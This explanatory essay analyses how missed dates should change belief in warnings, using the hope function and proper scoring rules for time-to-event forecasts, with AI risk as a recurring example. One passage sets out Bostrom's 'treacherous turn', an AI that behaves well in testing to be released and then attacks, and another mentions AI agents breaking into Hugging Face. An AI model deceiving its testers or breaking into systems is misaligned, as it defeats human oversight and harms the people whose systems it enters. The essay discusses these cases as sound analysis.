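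Alexander applies the same reasoning to AI. He says critics of SB 1047, a California bill on safety testing for the largest AI models, argued that safety advocates had worried about each earlier size of model and each had turned out to be safe. How much this record counts against the advocates depends on how likely they thought danger was at each size.

The arithmetic is correct, but the 2 percent is Alexander's own guess at what worried people meant. His defence applies to a real warning only if there is evidence that the person gave a low probability at the time.

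### What a fruitless search does to hope

The patient in Alexander's story confuses the probability that the drug has a deadly dose within reach with the probability that the next dose is the deadly one. These probabilities can move in opposite directions, as *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) shows for people who are looking or waiting for something that may not be there.

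One of their problems concerns a lost letter. There is an 80 percent chance that it is in a desk, where it is equally likely to be in any of eight drawers. Each empty drawer should make the searcher less confident that the letter is in the desk but more confident that it is in the next drawer. The chance that it is in the desk falls to 78 percent after one empty drawer, 67 percent after four and 33 percent after seven. The chance that it is in the *next* drawer starts at 10 percent and rises to 11, 17 and 33 percent at those same points. The formula is the same as before, with *F* equal to the share of drawers already searched.

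The same mathematics applies when the awaited event is bad. Falk and colleagues describe police searching a neighbourhood house by house for an escaped prisoner. Each empty house makes it less likely that the prisoner is in the neighbourhood at all, but the police are right to grow more alert at each new door.

Few people work this out unaided. The researchers gave such problems to 61 students. None produced a correct set of numbers, and only 12 got both directions right. In two-thirds of the answers, the student assumed that one of the two probabilities stays fixed. Some kept the chance for the whole desk at 80 percent no matter how many drawers were empty, much as a believer might stay just as confident that a disaster is coming. Others kept the chance for each drawer at 10 percent and so missed the rising chance for the next drawer.

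The researchers helped the students by adding two locked drawers to represent the 20 percent chance that the letter was elsewhere, so the students could count drawers instead of calculating. A third of one group and more than half of another then solved the problem, but none of them could apply the method to a similar problem about a late bus.

Suppose someone sees a 50 percent chance of a disaster within ten years, with every year equally likely. This is like having twenty equally likely boxes, one for each of the ten years and ten for "not in this period". After five years without a disaster, fifteen boxes remain, and five of them are years. The chance of a disaster within the original ten years has fallen from 50 to 33 percent, but the chance of one in the coming year has risen from 5 to nearly 7 percent.

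### Does each step start afresh?

The next step becomes riskier in these examples because a drawer is ruled out once it has been searched. If an absent-minded searcher might search any drawer again, both probabilities fall. Falk and colleagues mention Russian roulette as a case where the risk can rise or fall. Someone picks one of two revolvers, knowing that one of them has a bullet in one of its six chambers. The risk on the first pull is 8 percent. After five harmless pulls, the risk on the sixth is 14 percent if nobody has spun the cylinder in between, but only about 5 percent if somebody spun it before every pull.

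Before judging a run of false alarms, it helps to ask whether each step without harm brought the danger closer or repeated the same gamble. Alexander makes a similar distinction with an invented character, Penny Panic, who says before every election that if the Republicans win, they will cancel elections and rule as dictators. He sees no reason why the chance of this should rise from one election to the next, as a drug's toxicity rises with the dose. Each term that passes without a dictatorship repeats the same gamble, so it makes Penny's warning less believable, both for the next term and in general.

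Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon treated the arrival of AI as a gamble of this kind in a 2012 passage quoted in an editor's note to the hope-function chapter. They imagined tossing a coin every year since 1956, the year of the field's founding conference, to decide whether AI would arrive. If the yearly chance were 10 percent, the probability of 56 years without AI would be only 0.3 percent, but if it were 1 percent, such a wait would be unsurprising. Half a century without AI was therefore strong evidence against people who had always thought it was imminent, but hardly any evidence against people who expected it to take a century or more.

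They called the model a great simplification, and its weakest part is the assumption that the chance of success stays constant, as it does with a coin. A computer in 1960 did not have the same chance of producing AI as one in 2012. When conditions change, early years without AI are weaker evidence about later years than they would be if the chance had stayed the same.

### When exposure rises

An example with invented numbers shows what the patient taking Alexander's drug overlooked. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the drug has a deadly threshold below 1,000 mg, and that the threshold, if there is one, is equally likely to be anywhere in that range.

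| Dose about to be taken | Chance of a threshold below 1,000 mg | Chance that this dose kills |
|---|---|---|
| 100 mg | 50% | 5% |
| 250 mg | 47% | 8% |
| 500 mg | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 mg | 33% | 33% |

After three safe doses, the patient is right to be less worried about the drug in general, but the next dose is more than six times as dangerous as the first. Part of the increase comes from the search effect, because safe doses narrow the range in which the threshold can lie. The rest comes from the larger step, since the next dose covers 500 mg of untested range and the first covered only 100 mg.

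Something similar happened in a French drug trial in January 2016. *Enhancing anandamide signalling through fatty acid amide hydrolase inhibition* (Couttas, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews the record of BIA 10-2474, a drug its makers hoped would treat pain and anxiety. The first 84 healthy volunteers had no reported adverse effects. The next group took 50 mg for five days. One died of bleeding in the brain, and four others went to hospital.

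The volunteers in the trial did not all face the same risk, and the early groups' results provided little evidence about a higher repeated dose. If the risk had been the same for everyone, those 84 clean results would have been reassuring, because even a 3.5 percent risk per person would have left only about a 5 percent chance of getting 84 in a row.

It wasn't obvious beforehand which kind of exposure mattered. Some early volunteers had taken a single dose of 100 mg, twice the size of the later 50 mg doses. Others had taken repeated doses of no more than 20 mg. Anyone who tracked only the largest single dose would have thought 50 mg was well inside the safe range. Animal studies provided better evidence, because some animals had died as researchers raised their doses. But most of those results became public only after the trial.

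The same problem arises with AI. Alexander measures exposure by the computation used to train a model, which is easy to count. But a model that does no harm while answering questions one at a time hasn't been tested on working alone for days, with access to other people's computers and many copies of itself to cooperate with. If the danger comes from autonomy, a long safe record with larger and larger chatbots may be like the single 100 mg dose.

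Rising exposure doesn't always make the next step riskier, because people learn from earlier steps and may build defences faster than the danger grows. Software companies that have spent a year fixing flaws found by one model are better prepared for its successor. Someone who says that past safety is weak evidence because exposure is rising should be able to name the exposure, show that it is rising, and explain why defences aren't keeping up.

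### Could the argument excuse any prophecy?

The main objection to Alexander's essay is that if a person can warn at every step and never be counted wrong, then it seems a preacher who announces the end of the world every year can't be counted wrong either. The objection's second part is that Alexander assumes what he needs to prove, because he picks events that are bound to happen eventually and then tells readers not to be impressed when they haven't happened yet.

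Under the formula, a missed date leaves belief unchanged in only two cases. One is *p* = 1, complete certainty that the event is coming. Falk and colleagues illustrate it with a Sherlock Holmes story in which the detective is sure that one of six plaster busts contains a pearl. However many empty busts he smashes, he remains certain. Alexander comes close to this certainty when he argues that a drug must become toxic at some dose, that Fidel Castro had to die at some age, and that AI has to become powerful at some point.

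Near-certainty was justified for Castro, but for AI it depends on the event. Alexander writes that it would be surprising if AI still couldn't hack important systems or help terrorists in the year 2500, and he has already been proved right about hacking. But near-certainty that AI will become dangerous in this sense doesn't carry over to the claim that it will wipe out humanity, which needs its own probability. If that probability is below 1 and the claim includes any timing, years that pass without extinction must lower it.

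But belief in the danger may fall slowly. If a real danger has a 2 percent chance of causing disaster at each step, it takes 109 steps without one to bring belief down from 50 percent to 10. If the steps are four-year presidential terms, that is more than 400 years. At that rate the objection has some force, because a warning that no one alive can expect to see refuted is close to unfalsifiable in practice.

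What keeps the low number honest is that it also applies before the date. A preacher who tells followers to sell their houses this month because the end is certain can't ask afterwards to be graded as if the chance had been 2 percent. The same goes for anyone who warns about AI. The probability that a person uses to call for action has to be the one that others use to grade the result, and it is best written down before the date arrives. (A 2 percent chance of a disaster may still justify a lot of precaution, but then the case for acting has to rest on 2 percent.)

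Belief in the danger is also immune to missed dates when *F* = 0, meaning that a real danger would give no sign of itself until it struck. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the philosopher's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes a future in which "alarmists" have been repeatedly wrong about robots and every improvement in AI has made it safer. Researchers test a new system, find it cooperative and release it, with disastrous results. Bostrom calls this the *treacherous turn*: a weak AI behaves well, perhaps because it has worked out that good behaviour will get it released, and attacks once it is too strong to stop. If the danger works this way, we should expect a dangerous system to behave well during testing.

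John Danaher, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), compares Nick Bostrom's argument about AI risk to the sceptical theists' answer to the problem of evil. They say that humans can't tell whether suffering that looks pointless really is. On Danaher's reading, Bostrom similarly argues that we can't conclude an AI is safe because it seems safe. Danaher thinks this reasoning may be absurd, since it resembles David Hume's doubt about whether the sun will rise tomorrow, which nobody lives by. But if it is right, he thinks people should be far more worried than Bostrom himself and should stop AI research altogether, because a system that already exists might only seem safe while it waits to act.

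This dilemma comes from setting *F* at exactly zero, which is a stronger assumption than necessary. It requires that no dangerous system ever slips up while it is still weak. Danaher notes that even Bostrom allows for a brief moment before an AI realises that it should hide its intentions. Suppose a dangerous line of AI systems had a 5 percent chance of giving itself away in each generation. Twenty generations without a slip would then lower belief in the danger from 50 percent to 26 percent, so the clean record would be modest evidence of safety.

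AI systems have already misbehaved. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so while people could still stop them. This isn't reassuring about AI in general, but it suggests that watching AI systems can reveal problems early, which also makes an absence of problems more informative.

A theory on which *F* is near zero also gets no support from the absence of the predicted harm so far. Anyone who holds it needs other evidence for a high *p*, such as experiments on whether models deceive their testers.

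### The danger and the person who warned

So far *F* has been a fact about the danger. But most people learn about dangers from someone else, and a missed date is also evidence about that person. In Alexander's example, you put the chance of a dictatorship in any one term at 0.00001 percent, Penny puts it at 90 percent, and you think each of you is equally likely to be right. Your combined estimate is 45 percent. After three uneventful terms it should be 0.09 percent, because the chance that Penny is right has fallen from 50 percent to 0.1 percent. If Penny had said 2 percent, you would have almost no reason to trust her less.

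Losing trust in Penny moves you back towards your own estimate, but not below it. Alexander makes the same point about a pundit who wrongly predicts that Castro will die this year. The mistake is a reason to go back to the life tables, not to conclude that Castro will live for ever. A discredited warning can be disregarded, but its failure isn't evidence of safety beyond what the quiet period itself provides.

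Alexander admits to making this mistake. In 2024 he dismissed claims that President Biden was in cognitive decline, partly because Republicans had made similar claims in 2020 and 2022 and Biden had then performed well in public. Alexander still thinks he was broadly right to distrust the party's political machine. But by his estimate, a man of Biden's age has about a 4 percent chance of developing dementia each year, so after two years without checking, he should have raised his estimate of the risk by about 8 percentage points, whoever was making the claims.

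A missed date can also show that someone misjudged the pace of a real change. An example, again with illustrative numbers, helps show how far this supports the defence that a warning was wrong only about timing. A medical student in 2016 thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI will ever take over the reading of scans, and half trusts Hinton about the speed. The student gives 25 percent to a fast takeover, which would have a 90 percent chance of happening within five years, and 25 percent to a slow one, which would have a 20 percent chance.

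By October 2021 nothing of the kind has happened. The chance of a fast takeover drops from 25 percent to about 3. The chance of a slow one rises from 25 percent to 28, because the quiet years are weaker evidence against a slow takeover than against a fast one. Overall belief in a takeover falls from 50 percent to 31.

Hinton could fairly reply that a slow takeover now looks a little more likely than before, and the student could just as fairly answer that a takeover looks much less likely overall and that the fast one, which was the reason to avoid radiology, has almost been ruled out. Other evidence, such as better results on image tests, might raise the overall probability again, but it has to be counted separately from the missed date.

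The student should trust Hinton less about speed, but working out how much less takes a longer series of forecasts and a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. The student would be wrong to cut belief in the takeover once because the date passed and again because Hinton gave the date, since the calculation above already includes the doubt about his timing. A further cut makes sense only if the student learns something new from the miss, for example that Hinton had misunderstood what radiologists do.

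## How do scoring rules grade a forecast of when something will happen?

A scoring rule usually gives a penalty, so lower scores are better. Knowing the rule can change what forecasters say. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that weather forecasters were "hedging" or "playing the system" because they often found it easier to work out how a forecast would affect their score than to predict the weather.

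Under a *proper* scoring rule this doesn't pay. Forecasters expect their lowest penalty when they report the probability they actually believe, and if the rule is *strictly* proper, any other report has a higher expected penalty. The rule now known as the Brier score has this property. It is the squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

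Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Suppose a forecaster believes a disaster has a 20 percent chance of happening and reports some probability *r*. The expected penalty is 0.2(1 − *r*)² + 0.8*r*², which simplifies to (*r* − 0.2)² + 0.16. It is lowest when *r* is 0.2. The remaining 0.16 comes from the forecaster's uncertainty about the disaster and does not depend on *r*.

The gap has to be squared. If the penalty were the plain gap between *r* and the outcome, the expected penalty would be 0.2 + 0.6*r*, which is lowest when *r* is zero. Anyone who thought a disaster was unlikely would then get the best expected score by calling it impossible.

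A score means little without something to compare it to. In Brier's example, ten forecasts of rain scored 0.19 on a version of his rule that runs from 0 to 2 because it counts "rain" and "no rain" separately. It rained three times out of ten, and forecasting 30 percent every time would have scored 0.42, so the forecasts showed some skill. The comparison also has to use the same questions. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) warn in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that scores from different sets of forecasts may differ only because some things are harder to predict.

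### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score looks only at *q*, the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

Logarithmic score = −ln(*q*)

Under the logarithmic score, the penalty is 0.69 if the forecaster gave the actual outcome a probability of 50 percent, 2.3 for 10 percent and 4.6 for 1 percent. It is infinite if the forecaster called the outcome impossible. The Brier score never goes above 1, so when a disaster happens, it gives nearly the same penalty to someone who gave it a 1 percent chance (0.98) as to someone who gave it 0.01 percent (0.9998). The logarithmic score penalizes the second forecaster twice as much as the first. This is a good reason to use it for rare disasters, where the difference between one chance in a hundred and one in ten thousand can determine whether anybody prepares.

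The drawback is that if an event the forecaster ruled out happens, their average score becomes infinitely bad, no matter how good their other forecasts are. Some graders cap the penalty to avoid this, but *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) points out that the capped rule is no longer proper.

For a forecast of a date, *q* becomes a density, the probability per year at the moment when the event occurs. The score gives no credit for near misses. If the event happens in year 6, someone who was certain of year 5 gets the same infinite penalty as someone who was certain of year 2. Statisticians disagree about whether this is a fault. Gneiting and Raftery cite the view that only the probability a scientist gave to values very close to the truth should matter, but note that atmospheric scientists have argued the opposite.

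The best way to grade a forecast probably depends on what the forecast is for. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count, such as the number of hospital beds needed on a certain day. The first centres on 60 beds and the second, which is narrower, on 80. The hospital turns out to need 190. The first forecast does slightly better under the logarithmic score because its wider spread gave 190 a slightly higher probability. But the second was more useful for people who had to prepare. A hospital that provided enough beds to leave only a 5 percent chance of a shortage, according to the forecast it used, would have had 128 beds under the second forecast and 118 under the first.

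### The CRPS

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) takes distance into account. Let *P*(*s*) be the forecast probability that the event has happened by time *s*, and let *O*(*s*) be 0 before the event and 1 from then on. Then

CRPS = ∫ (*P*(*s*) − *O*(*s*))² d*s*.

At each moment, the squared gap is the Brier score for the question "Has it happened by now?", and the CRPS adds up these scores over time. If the forecaster names a single date with certainty, the CRPS is the distance between that date and the event, in years. If the forecaster spreads probability over several dates, the CRPS is the average distance from those dates to the event, minus half the average distance between two dates drawn at random from the forecast. The subtraction reduces the penalty for forecasters who admit uncertainty.

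Take three invented forecasters and a ten-year horizon. Ann is certain that the event will come exactly two years from now. Ben spreads his probability evenly over the ten years. Carla is certain that it won't come within ten years. Their penalties are:

| Situation | Ann (year 2) | Ben (evenly spread) | Carla (not within ten years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event comes after 6 years | 4 | 0.93 | 4 |
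| No event within 10 years | 8 | 3.33 | 0 |
| Scored after 3 years, no event yet | 1 | 0.09 | 0 |

When the event happens after six years, Ann has been completely wrong for four years, from year 2 to year 6. Carla is right for the first six years, then completely wrong for four, from year 6 to year 10. Ben's probability that the event has happened rises by 10 percentage points a year, so he is never far wrong for long. He scores 0.72 before the event and 0.21 after it.

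So an early warner can tie with a denier, even though the event came and the denier had ruled it out. Ann had the direction right, but anyone who relied on her forecast would have wrongly believed for four years that the event had already arrived or was overdue. The CRPS counts those years the same as the four in which Carla's followers would have been caught unprepared. If being caught unprepared is much worse, a grader can choose a different proper rule. Gneiting and Raftery explain that each proper rule for yes/no forecasts amounts to a way of weighting people who differ in how much a false alarm harms them compared with a missed event, and that the Brier score weights all of these people equally. The grader has to choose the weights before seeing the outcome, because choosing them afterward would let the grader pick the winner.

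The tie also depends on the horizon. If Carla had said "not within twenty years" and the grader had scored all twenty, her penalty would have been 14 while Ann's stayed at 4.

If the event happens after six years, the logarithmic score gives Ann and Carla the same infinite penalty and Ben a penalty of 2.3. If ten years pass without the event, Ben's penalty is infinite too, because his forecast, though it looks cautious, left no probability for the event taking more than ten years.

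### Scoring before the event has happened

Most warnings about AI are like the last row of the table, where a grader has to score them before anyone knows how they will turn out. Statisticians call this *censoring*, meaning that we know only that the event has not happened yet. The term comes from research on survival times, in which some patients are still alive when a study ends.

If the event comes after six years, the three penalties develop like this:

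| Scored after | Ann | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 6 years (the event happens) | 4 | 0.72 | 0 |
| 8 years | 4 | 0.91 | 2 |
| 10 years | 4 | 0.93 | 4 |

Carla has a perfect score until the day of the event, and she stays ahead of Ben for about ten months after it. Anyone who denies a danger will lead every ranking made before the danger arrives, whether or not it is real. The size of the lead is more informative. After three years without the event, Carla leads Ann by a full year but Ben by only 0.09 years, because Ben had always thought three such years were likely.

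Scoring only the forecasts whose events have already happened produces wrong rankings, as Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) show in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*. They instead cut off both the forecast and the outcome at the scoring date, and call the result a *threshold-weighted* score. In the CRPS, the integral runs only from now to that date, as in the table above. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster gets the usual penalty if the event has happened. If it hasn't, the penalty is −ln(1 − *P*), where *P* is the probability the forecaster gave to its happening by the scoring date. After three years without the event, Ben's penalty is −ln(0.7), or 0.36.

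Both versions are proper in a limited sense. Forecasters can't improve their expected score by misreporting their beliefs about the period up to the scoring date, and their score doesn't depend on what they say about later dates.

### Five forecasters and an improper rule

Taggart and colleagues at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology tested the rules on 10,000 simulated products, each of which fails after three random stretches that average three months, two months and one month. Five forecasters predict when each product will fail. The first knows only the overall pattern of failures, the second also knows how long the first stretch lasted, and the third knows the first two stretches. The other two also know the first two stretches, but one expects the last stretch to be half its true average length, and the other expects it to be three times that average. The third forecaster, who knows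 two stretches and is unbiased, should score best.

| Forecaster | CRPS | Logarithmic score | Linear score (improper) | CRPS, failures within 4 months only (improper) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the overall pattern | 1.374 | 2.275 | −0.122 | 1.749 |
| Knows one stretch | 0.949 | 1.858 | −0.186 | 0.841 |
| Knows two stretches | 0.495 | 0.992 | −0.502 | 0.315 |
| Knows two stretches, biased early | 0.576 | 1.290 | −0.670 | 0.237 |
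| Knows two stretches, biased late | 1.001 | 1.429 | −0.251 | 1.127 |

The forecaster expected to win has the lowest penalty under the CRPS and the logarithmic score. The linear score, which rewards forecasters in proportion to the probability density they gave the true date, ranks the forecaster with the early bias first. The last stretch is more likely to end soon after it begins than at any later time. A forecaster who exaggerates this often earns a large reward, and the linear score penalizes them too little the rest of the time.

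The early forecaster also wins if the grader looks only at the products that failed within four months, which are about 21 percent of the total. People do the same thing when they judge a group of warnings only by the ones that have come true so far. This favors early forecasts because it counts the early failures and leaves out the products that lasted longer than forecast.

The early bias worsens the score surprisingly little under the proper rules. The early forecaster still beat everyone with less information by a wide margin. By analogy, a person who understands a technology well but expects everything slightly too soon may be a better guide than an unbiased person who knows less. Larger errors can cancel the advantage. The late forecaster was off by two months on average, instead of half a month. Under the CRPS, that forecaster scored worse than the one who knew only one stretch, but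 under the logarithmic score still scored much better.

The ranking under the CRPS also depends on when one scores the forecasts. With a cut-off at six months, the late forecaster does better, with a CRPS of 0.380 against 0.440 for the forecaster who knows one stretch. At twelve months the order reverses, and the late forecaster has 0.943 against 0.920. Both scores are proper and neither ranking is a mistake, because the late forecaster was more useful to people who had to make decisions in the first six months.

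An earlier attempt to deal with censoring has a less obvious flaw. *Countdown Regression* (2018) introduced a "survival-CRPS" as a proper rule. If the event hasn't happened by the scoring date, the rule penalizes only the probability placed before that date, so all later dates score the same. If the event has happened, the rule uses the full CRPS, which penalizes a date just after the scoring date less than a much later one. Forecasters can therefore improve their expected score by moving their late dates closer to the scoring date. In the simulation, scored after two months, the early forecaster again came first.

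### Medians, means and most likely years

Many people who forecast AI give a single date instead of a full distribution, and whether a grader can score it depends on what the date stands for. A median is the easiest to score. The grader moves a median that falls after the scoring date back to that date, even if the event has already happened, and treats an event that hasn't happened as if it came on the scoring date. The penalty is the distance between the median and the event date after these adjustments. Taggart and colleagues prove that this method still rewards honest forecasts under censoring, when the event may not have happened by the scoring date, and that it also works for ranges such as "a 50 percent chance of falling between these two dates".

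They also prove that nothing comparable exists for a mean, or expected date. Two forecasters can agree completely about the next ten years and still have different means, because one expects the later cases to take much longer, and no score based on those ten years can show which forecaster is right.

The mode, or most likely date, is worse still, because according to Taggart and colleagues no rule can reward honest reports of it, even after every event has happened. The year in the title of *AI 2027* was a mode, so a grader should use the authors' medians or, better, their full distributions. In April 2025, two of the authors had medians for AGI of 2028 and 2031. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, both medians will get a penalty of zero. The two authors' scores will be the same until the earlier median has passed, even if AGI arrives before then.

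If the scoring date is too early, even a lot of data may not show which forecaster is better. In their simulation, Taggart and colleagues asked each forecaster for the date by which they were 90 percent sure a product would fail, and scored the answers after six months. For the two least informed forecasters, both dates fell after the cut-off in about 97 percent of cases, so they scored the same. Ten thousand products were too few to show which of the two was better, but with 500,000 the better informed one scored better.

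A high share of unresolved cases isn't always so damaging. Taggart and colleagues also compared two flood-forecasting systems on 665 occasions, using a seven-day horizon. On more than 81 percent of them, the river did not reach minor flood level within the week. The threshold-weighted CRPS still separated the systems, with average penalties of 3.3 and 3.7 hours.

### Events that may never happen

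Ben's forecast assumes that the event will happen. For many dangers, an honest forecast leaves some probability that the event will never happen, so *P*(*s*) levels off below 1. If a forecaster gives 50 percent to "never" and the event happens, the gap of 0.5 remains forever, and without a horizon the CRPS penalty grows without limit. The threshold-weighted versions still work because they stop counting at the scoring date.

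Suppose Dan sees a 50 percent chance that the event comes within ten years, with every year equally likely. His penalty is 1.63 if it comes after six years and 0.83 if it doesn't come within ten. Ben's penalties were 0.93 and 3.33, so Dan does slightly worse than Ben in the first case and much better in the second.

A ten-year score is the same whether the event comes in year 11 or never. If Ann says after ten years that the event is still coming, she may be right, but the score is no evidence for it. She would have to make a new forecast with a new horizon, and the penalty of 8 from the old one would stand.

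### When forecasts have different amounts of follow-up

A warning from 2016 has had ten years to come true, while one from April 2025 has had less than two. Medical researchers have the same problem when patients join or leave a study at different times. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, extend the cut-off method to this case. They apply the same cut-off to each forecast as to its outcome, then score the forecast. If they don't know when a patient's follow-up would have ended, they average over the possible times, using estimates that don't depend on the forecast.

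Some older methods used the forecast's own probabilities to fill in outcomes hidden by censoring. Jonkers and colleagues simulated four kinds of censoring and compared five forecasts under each, one of which was the true distribution. Their own scores always ranked the true distribution first. Under several of the older methods it sometimes came second, and under one kind of censoring it came last. A grader makes a similar mistake by asking forecasters how likely their event is to still happen and giving them credit for the answer.

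Jonkers and colleagues give two limits that apply equally to AI. Two years of data can't test a claim about five years without extrapolation. Follow-up must also end for reasons unrelated to the event, after allowing for what the researchers know about each patient. They apply their method to kidney injury in intensive care, where patients leave because they are discharged or die, and either may depend on how ill they were. The same problem arises with AI warnings if people withdraw a forecast when its date begins to look bad, or if commentators stop checking a prediction once it becomes embarrassing. Keeping the original forecast on record until its horizon ends avoids both.

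### Partial credit

People who were wrong about a date often ask for credit for being close. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) once tried to give such credit through the scoring rule for its influenza forecasting contest. Teams gave probabilities for the week the flu season would begin and the week it would peak. The CDC added the probabilities for the correct week and the weeks on either side, then took the logarithm of the sum. Supporters argued that this measured "accuracy of practical significance", since a week rarely matters much to a hospital.

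Bracher (2019) showed in *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score* that a team can lower its expected penalty by claiming more certainty than it has. Suppose the team believes that the peak will come in week 3, 4 or 5, with equal probability. Reporting this honestly gives an expected penalty of 0.27, while claiming to be certain of week 4 gives a penalty of zero whichever of the three weeks is right.

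The tolerance can also reward a team for shifting its forecast away from the week it considers most likely. In another of Bracher's examples, a team believes week 2 has a 60 percent chance and divides the rest over weeks 3 to 6. Its best report gives about 91 percent to week 3, 9 percent to week 5 and nothing to week 2, which lowers the expected penalty from 0.42 to 0.26. Anyone who took this report as the team's actual belief would be badly misled.

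Bracher then altered the real forecasts of a successful team from the 2016/17 season in the same way. The average penalty fell for all seven quantities in the contest. For the week of onset, it fell from 0.39 to 0.33. He strongly doubted that anyone had cheated on purpose, but teams that tune their models to a score can exploit it without noticing. *Fast and accurate influenza forecasting in the United States with Inferno* reports that the contest counted only the exact week or value from the 2019/20 season onward.

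The CDC at least announced its tolerance in advance and applied it to everyone. Partial credit granted after the fact has neither safeguard. If a sympathetic grader forgives Ann's four-year error because she was "basically right", her penalty falls from 4 to zero. Carla could say that her forecast was also only four years off. The grader's preference would then break the tie, and forecasters who expected forgiveness for early dates but not for late ones would have a reason to predict early dates.

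The CRPS already penalizes a forecast less for being closer. When the event came after six years, someone who had been certain of year 5 would have had a penalty of 1, compared with Ann's 4. Forecasters also can't expect to lower their penalty by misreporting their beliefs. Someone who believes in Ben's even spread expects a penalty of 1.67 from reporting it, 2.5 from claiming certainty about year 5, 3.4 from claiming certainty about year 2, and 5 from denying that the event will come within ten years.

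### Judging only the disasters

Scoring only the events that have happened is a problem even without censoring. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday. People then ask whether the shortage was forecast, but they don't check the forecasts for ordinary days. A forecaster who knows this has an incentive to exaggerate the chance of extreme events, because their forecasts are reviewed only when such an event has happened.

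Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues measured the effect in a simulation in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015). One forecaster made the best use of the available information, and an "extremist" added a large constant to each of that forecaster's predictions. Over 10,000 cases, the extremist's average error was about four times as large, at 2.51 against 0.64. But on the most extreme 5 percent of outcomes, the extremist's error was smaller, at 1.16 against 1.35.

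The same thing can reverse a comparison between real forecasting systems. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, tested three AI weather models and a conventional physics-based one on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. The physics-based model tended to do best when they scored only the records that occurred, but the AI models generally did better once false alarms also counted. The physics-based model predicted records more often, so most of its penalty came from false alarms, while the AI models were penalized mostly for missing records.

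This doesn't settle which kind of model is better, because one of the scores that counts false alarms penalises them three times as heavily as misses of the same size, which favours cautious models. But a grader who ignores false alarms will give a very high score to someone who predicts disaster every year.

### What no rule can score

To apply any of these rules, a grader needs to know what probability the forecaster gave to the event by each date. The warning OpenAI issued with GPT-2 had no date or probability, so it can't be scored. Hinton said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outdo radiologists within five years. The logarithmic penalty for the missed date is 2.3 if the grader takes "completely obvious" to mean 90 percent, and twice that, 4.6, if the grader takes it to mean 99 percent.

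Vague words also let a forecaster choose a probability after the outcome is known. Amodei told the Senate in 2023 that there was a "substantial risk" of AI filling in the missing steps for a biological weapon. If that meant 60 percent, the Brier penalty would be 0.16 if the event happened and 0.36 if it didn't. If it meant 10 percent, the penalties would be 0.81 and 0.01. A forecaster who never has to give a number can claim to have meant 60 percent if the event happens and 10 percent if it doesn't. A grader can at most calculate a range of scores for several plausible readings.

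A single event is also poor evidence of skill, however well it is scored. After the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, Lerch and colleagues recall, newspapers credited the economists who had predicted it with superior foresight. Even if Ben is exactly right that the event is equally likely to come at any moment in the ten years, he will have the lowest CRPS of the three only half the time. Ann will beat him if the event comes in roughly the first three years (a 32 percent chance), and Carla will beat him if it comes late (an 18 percent chance).

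More forecasts would soon show that Ann's are worse than Ben's. Over ten independent events of the same kind, her total penalty would be lower than his only about 1 percent of the time. But ten events in one person's account of how AI will develop are not independent. In *AI 2027*, each stage of automation makes the next one possible, so a delay in the first would probably delay the others. A grader who counted each late date separately would be counting much the same error several times.

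## How do storm, earthquake and financial forecasters grade an alarm that came too early?

Scoring rules need probabilities, but many warnings are plain alarms that are either on or off. Forecasters who issue such alarms grade them by sorting cases into a table with four cells:

| | Event follows | No event follows |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Hit | False alarm |
| No alarm | Miss | Correct silence |

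The hit rate is the share of events that an alarm preceded, or hits / (hits + misses). The false-alarm ratio is the share of alarms that no event followed, or false alarms / (hits + false alarms). Neither number means much until the grader decides how long an alarm lasts.

### How long does an alarm last?

Suppose a stock-market analyst warns of a crash every fourth January for forty years, and one crash happens in each of the ten four-year stretches. If a crash comes 14 months after the warning, the warning is a false alarm under a one-year window and a hit under a two-year window. With invented numbers, the analyst's whole record might look like this:

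| Window | Hits | False alarms | False-alarm ratio | Share of time on alarm | Hits expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1 | 9 | 90% | 12.5% | 1.25 |
| 1 year | 3 | 7 | 70% | 25% | 2.5 |
| 2 years | 5 | 5 | 50% | 50% | 5 |
| 4 years | 10 | 0 | 0% | 100% | 10 |

Widening the window takes the analyst from nine false alarms to none, though the analyst knows no more about markets. The last column gives the number of hits expected from the same amount of alarm time if each crash were equally likely at any moment in its stretch. Only the one-year window beats chance, by half a crash, and someone guessing would do at least that well 47 percent of the time. With a four-year window, the alarm is always on, so every crash counts as a hit.

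Earthquake forecasters make this comparison with a Molchan diagram, named after the seismologist George Molchan. The horizontal axis shows the share of time that alarms cover, and the vertical axis shows the share of events missed. A forecaster who never warns is at the top left, and one who always warns is at the bottom right. Random alarms fall on the straight line between these corners, because covering 30 percent of the time at random catches about 30 percent of the events.

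A forecaster's skill is the distance below that line. Under the one-year window, the analyst misses 70 percent of crashes with alarms covering 25 percent of the time, which is 5 points below the line. Someone who missed 30 percent of crashes with alarms covering 10 percent of the time would be 60 points below it. A longer window moves a forecaster down and to the right, and it improves skill only if the percentage of crashes missed falls by more than the percentage of time covered by alarms rises.

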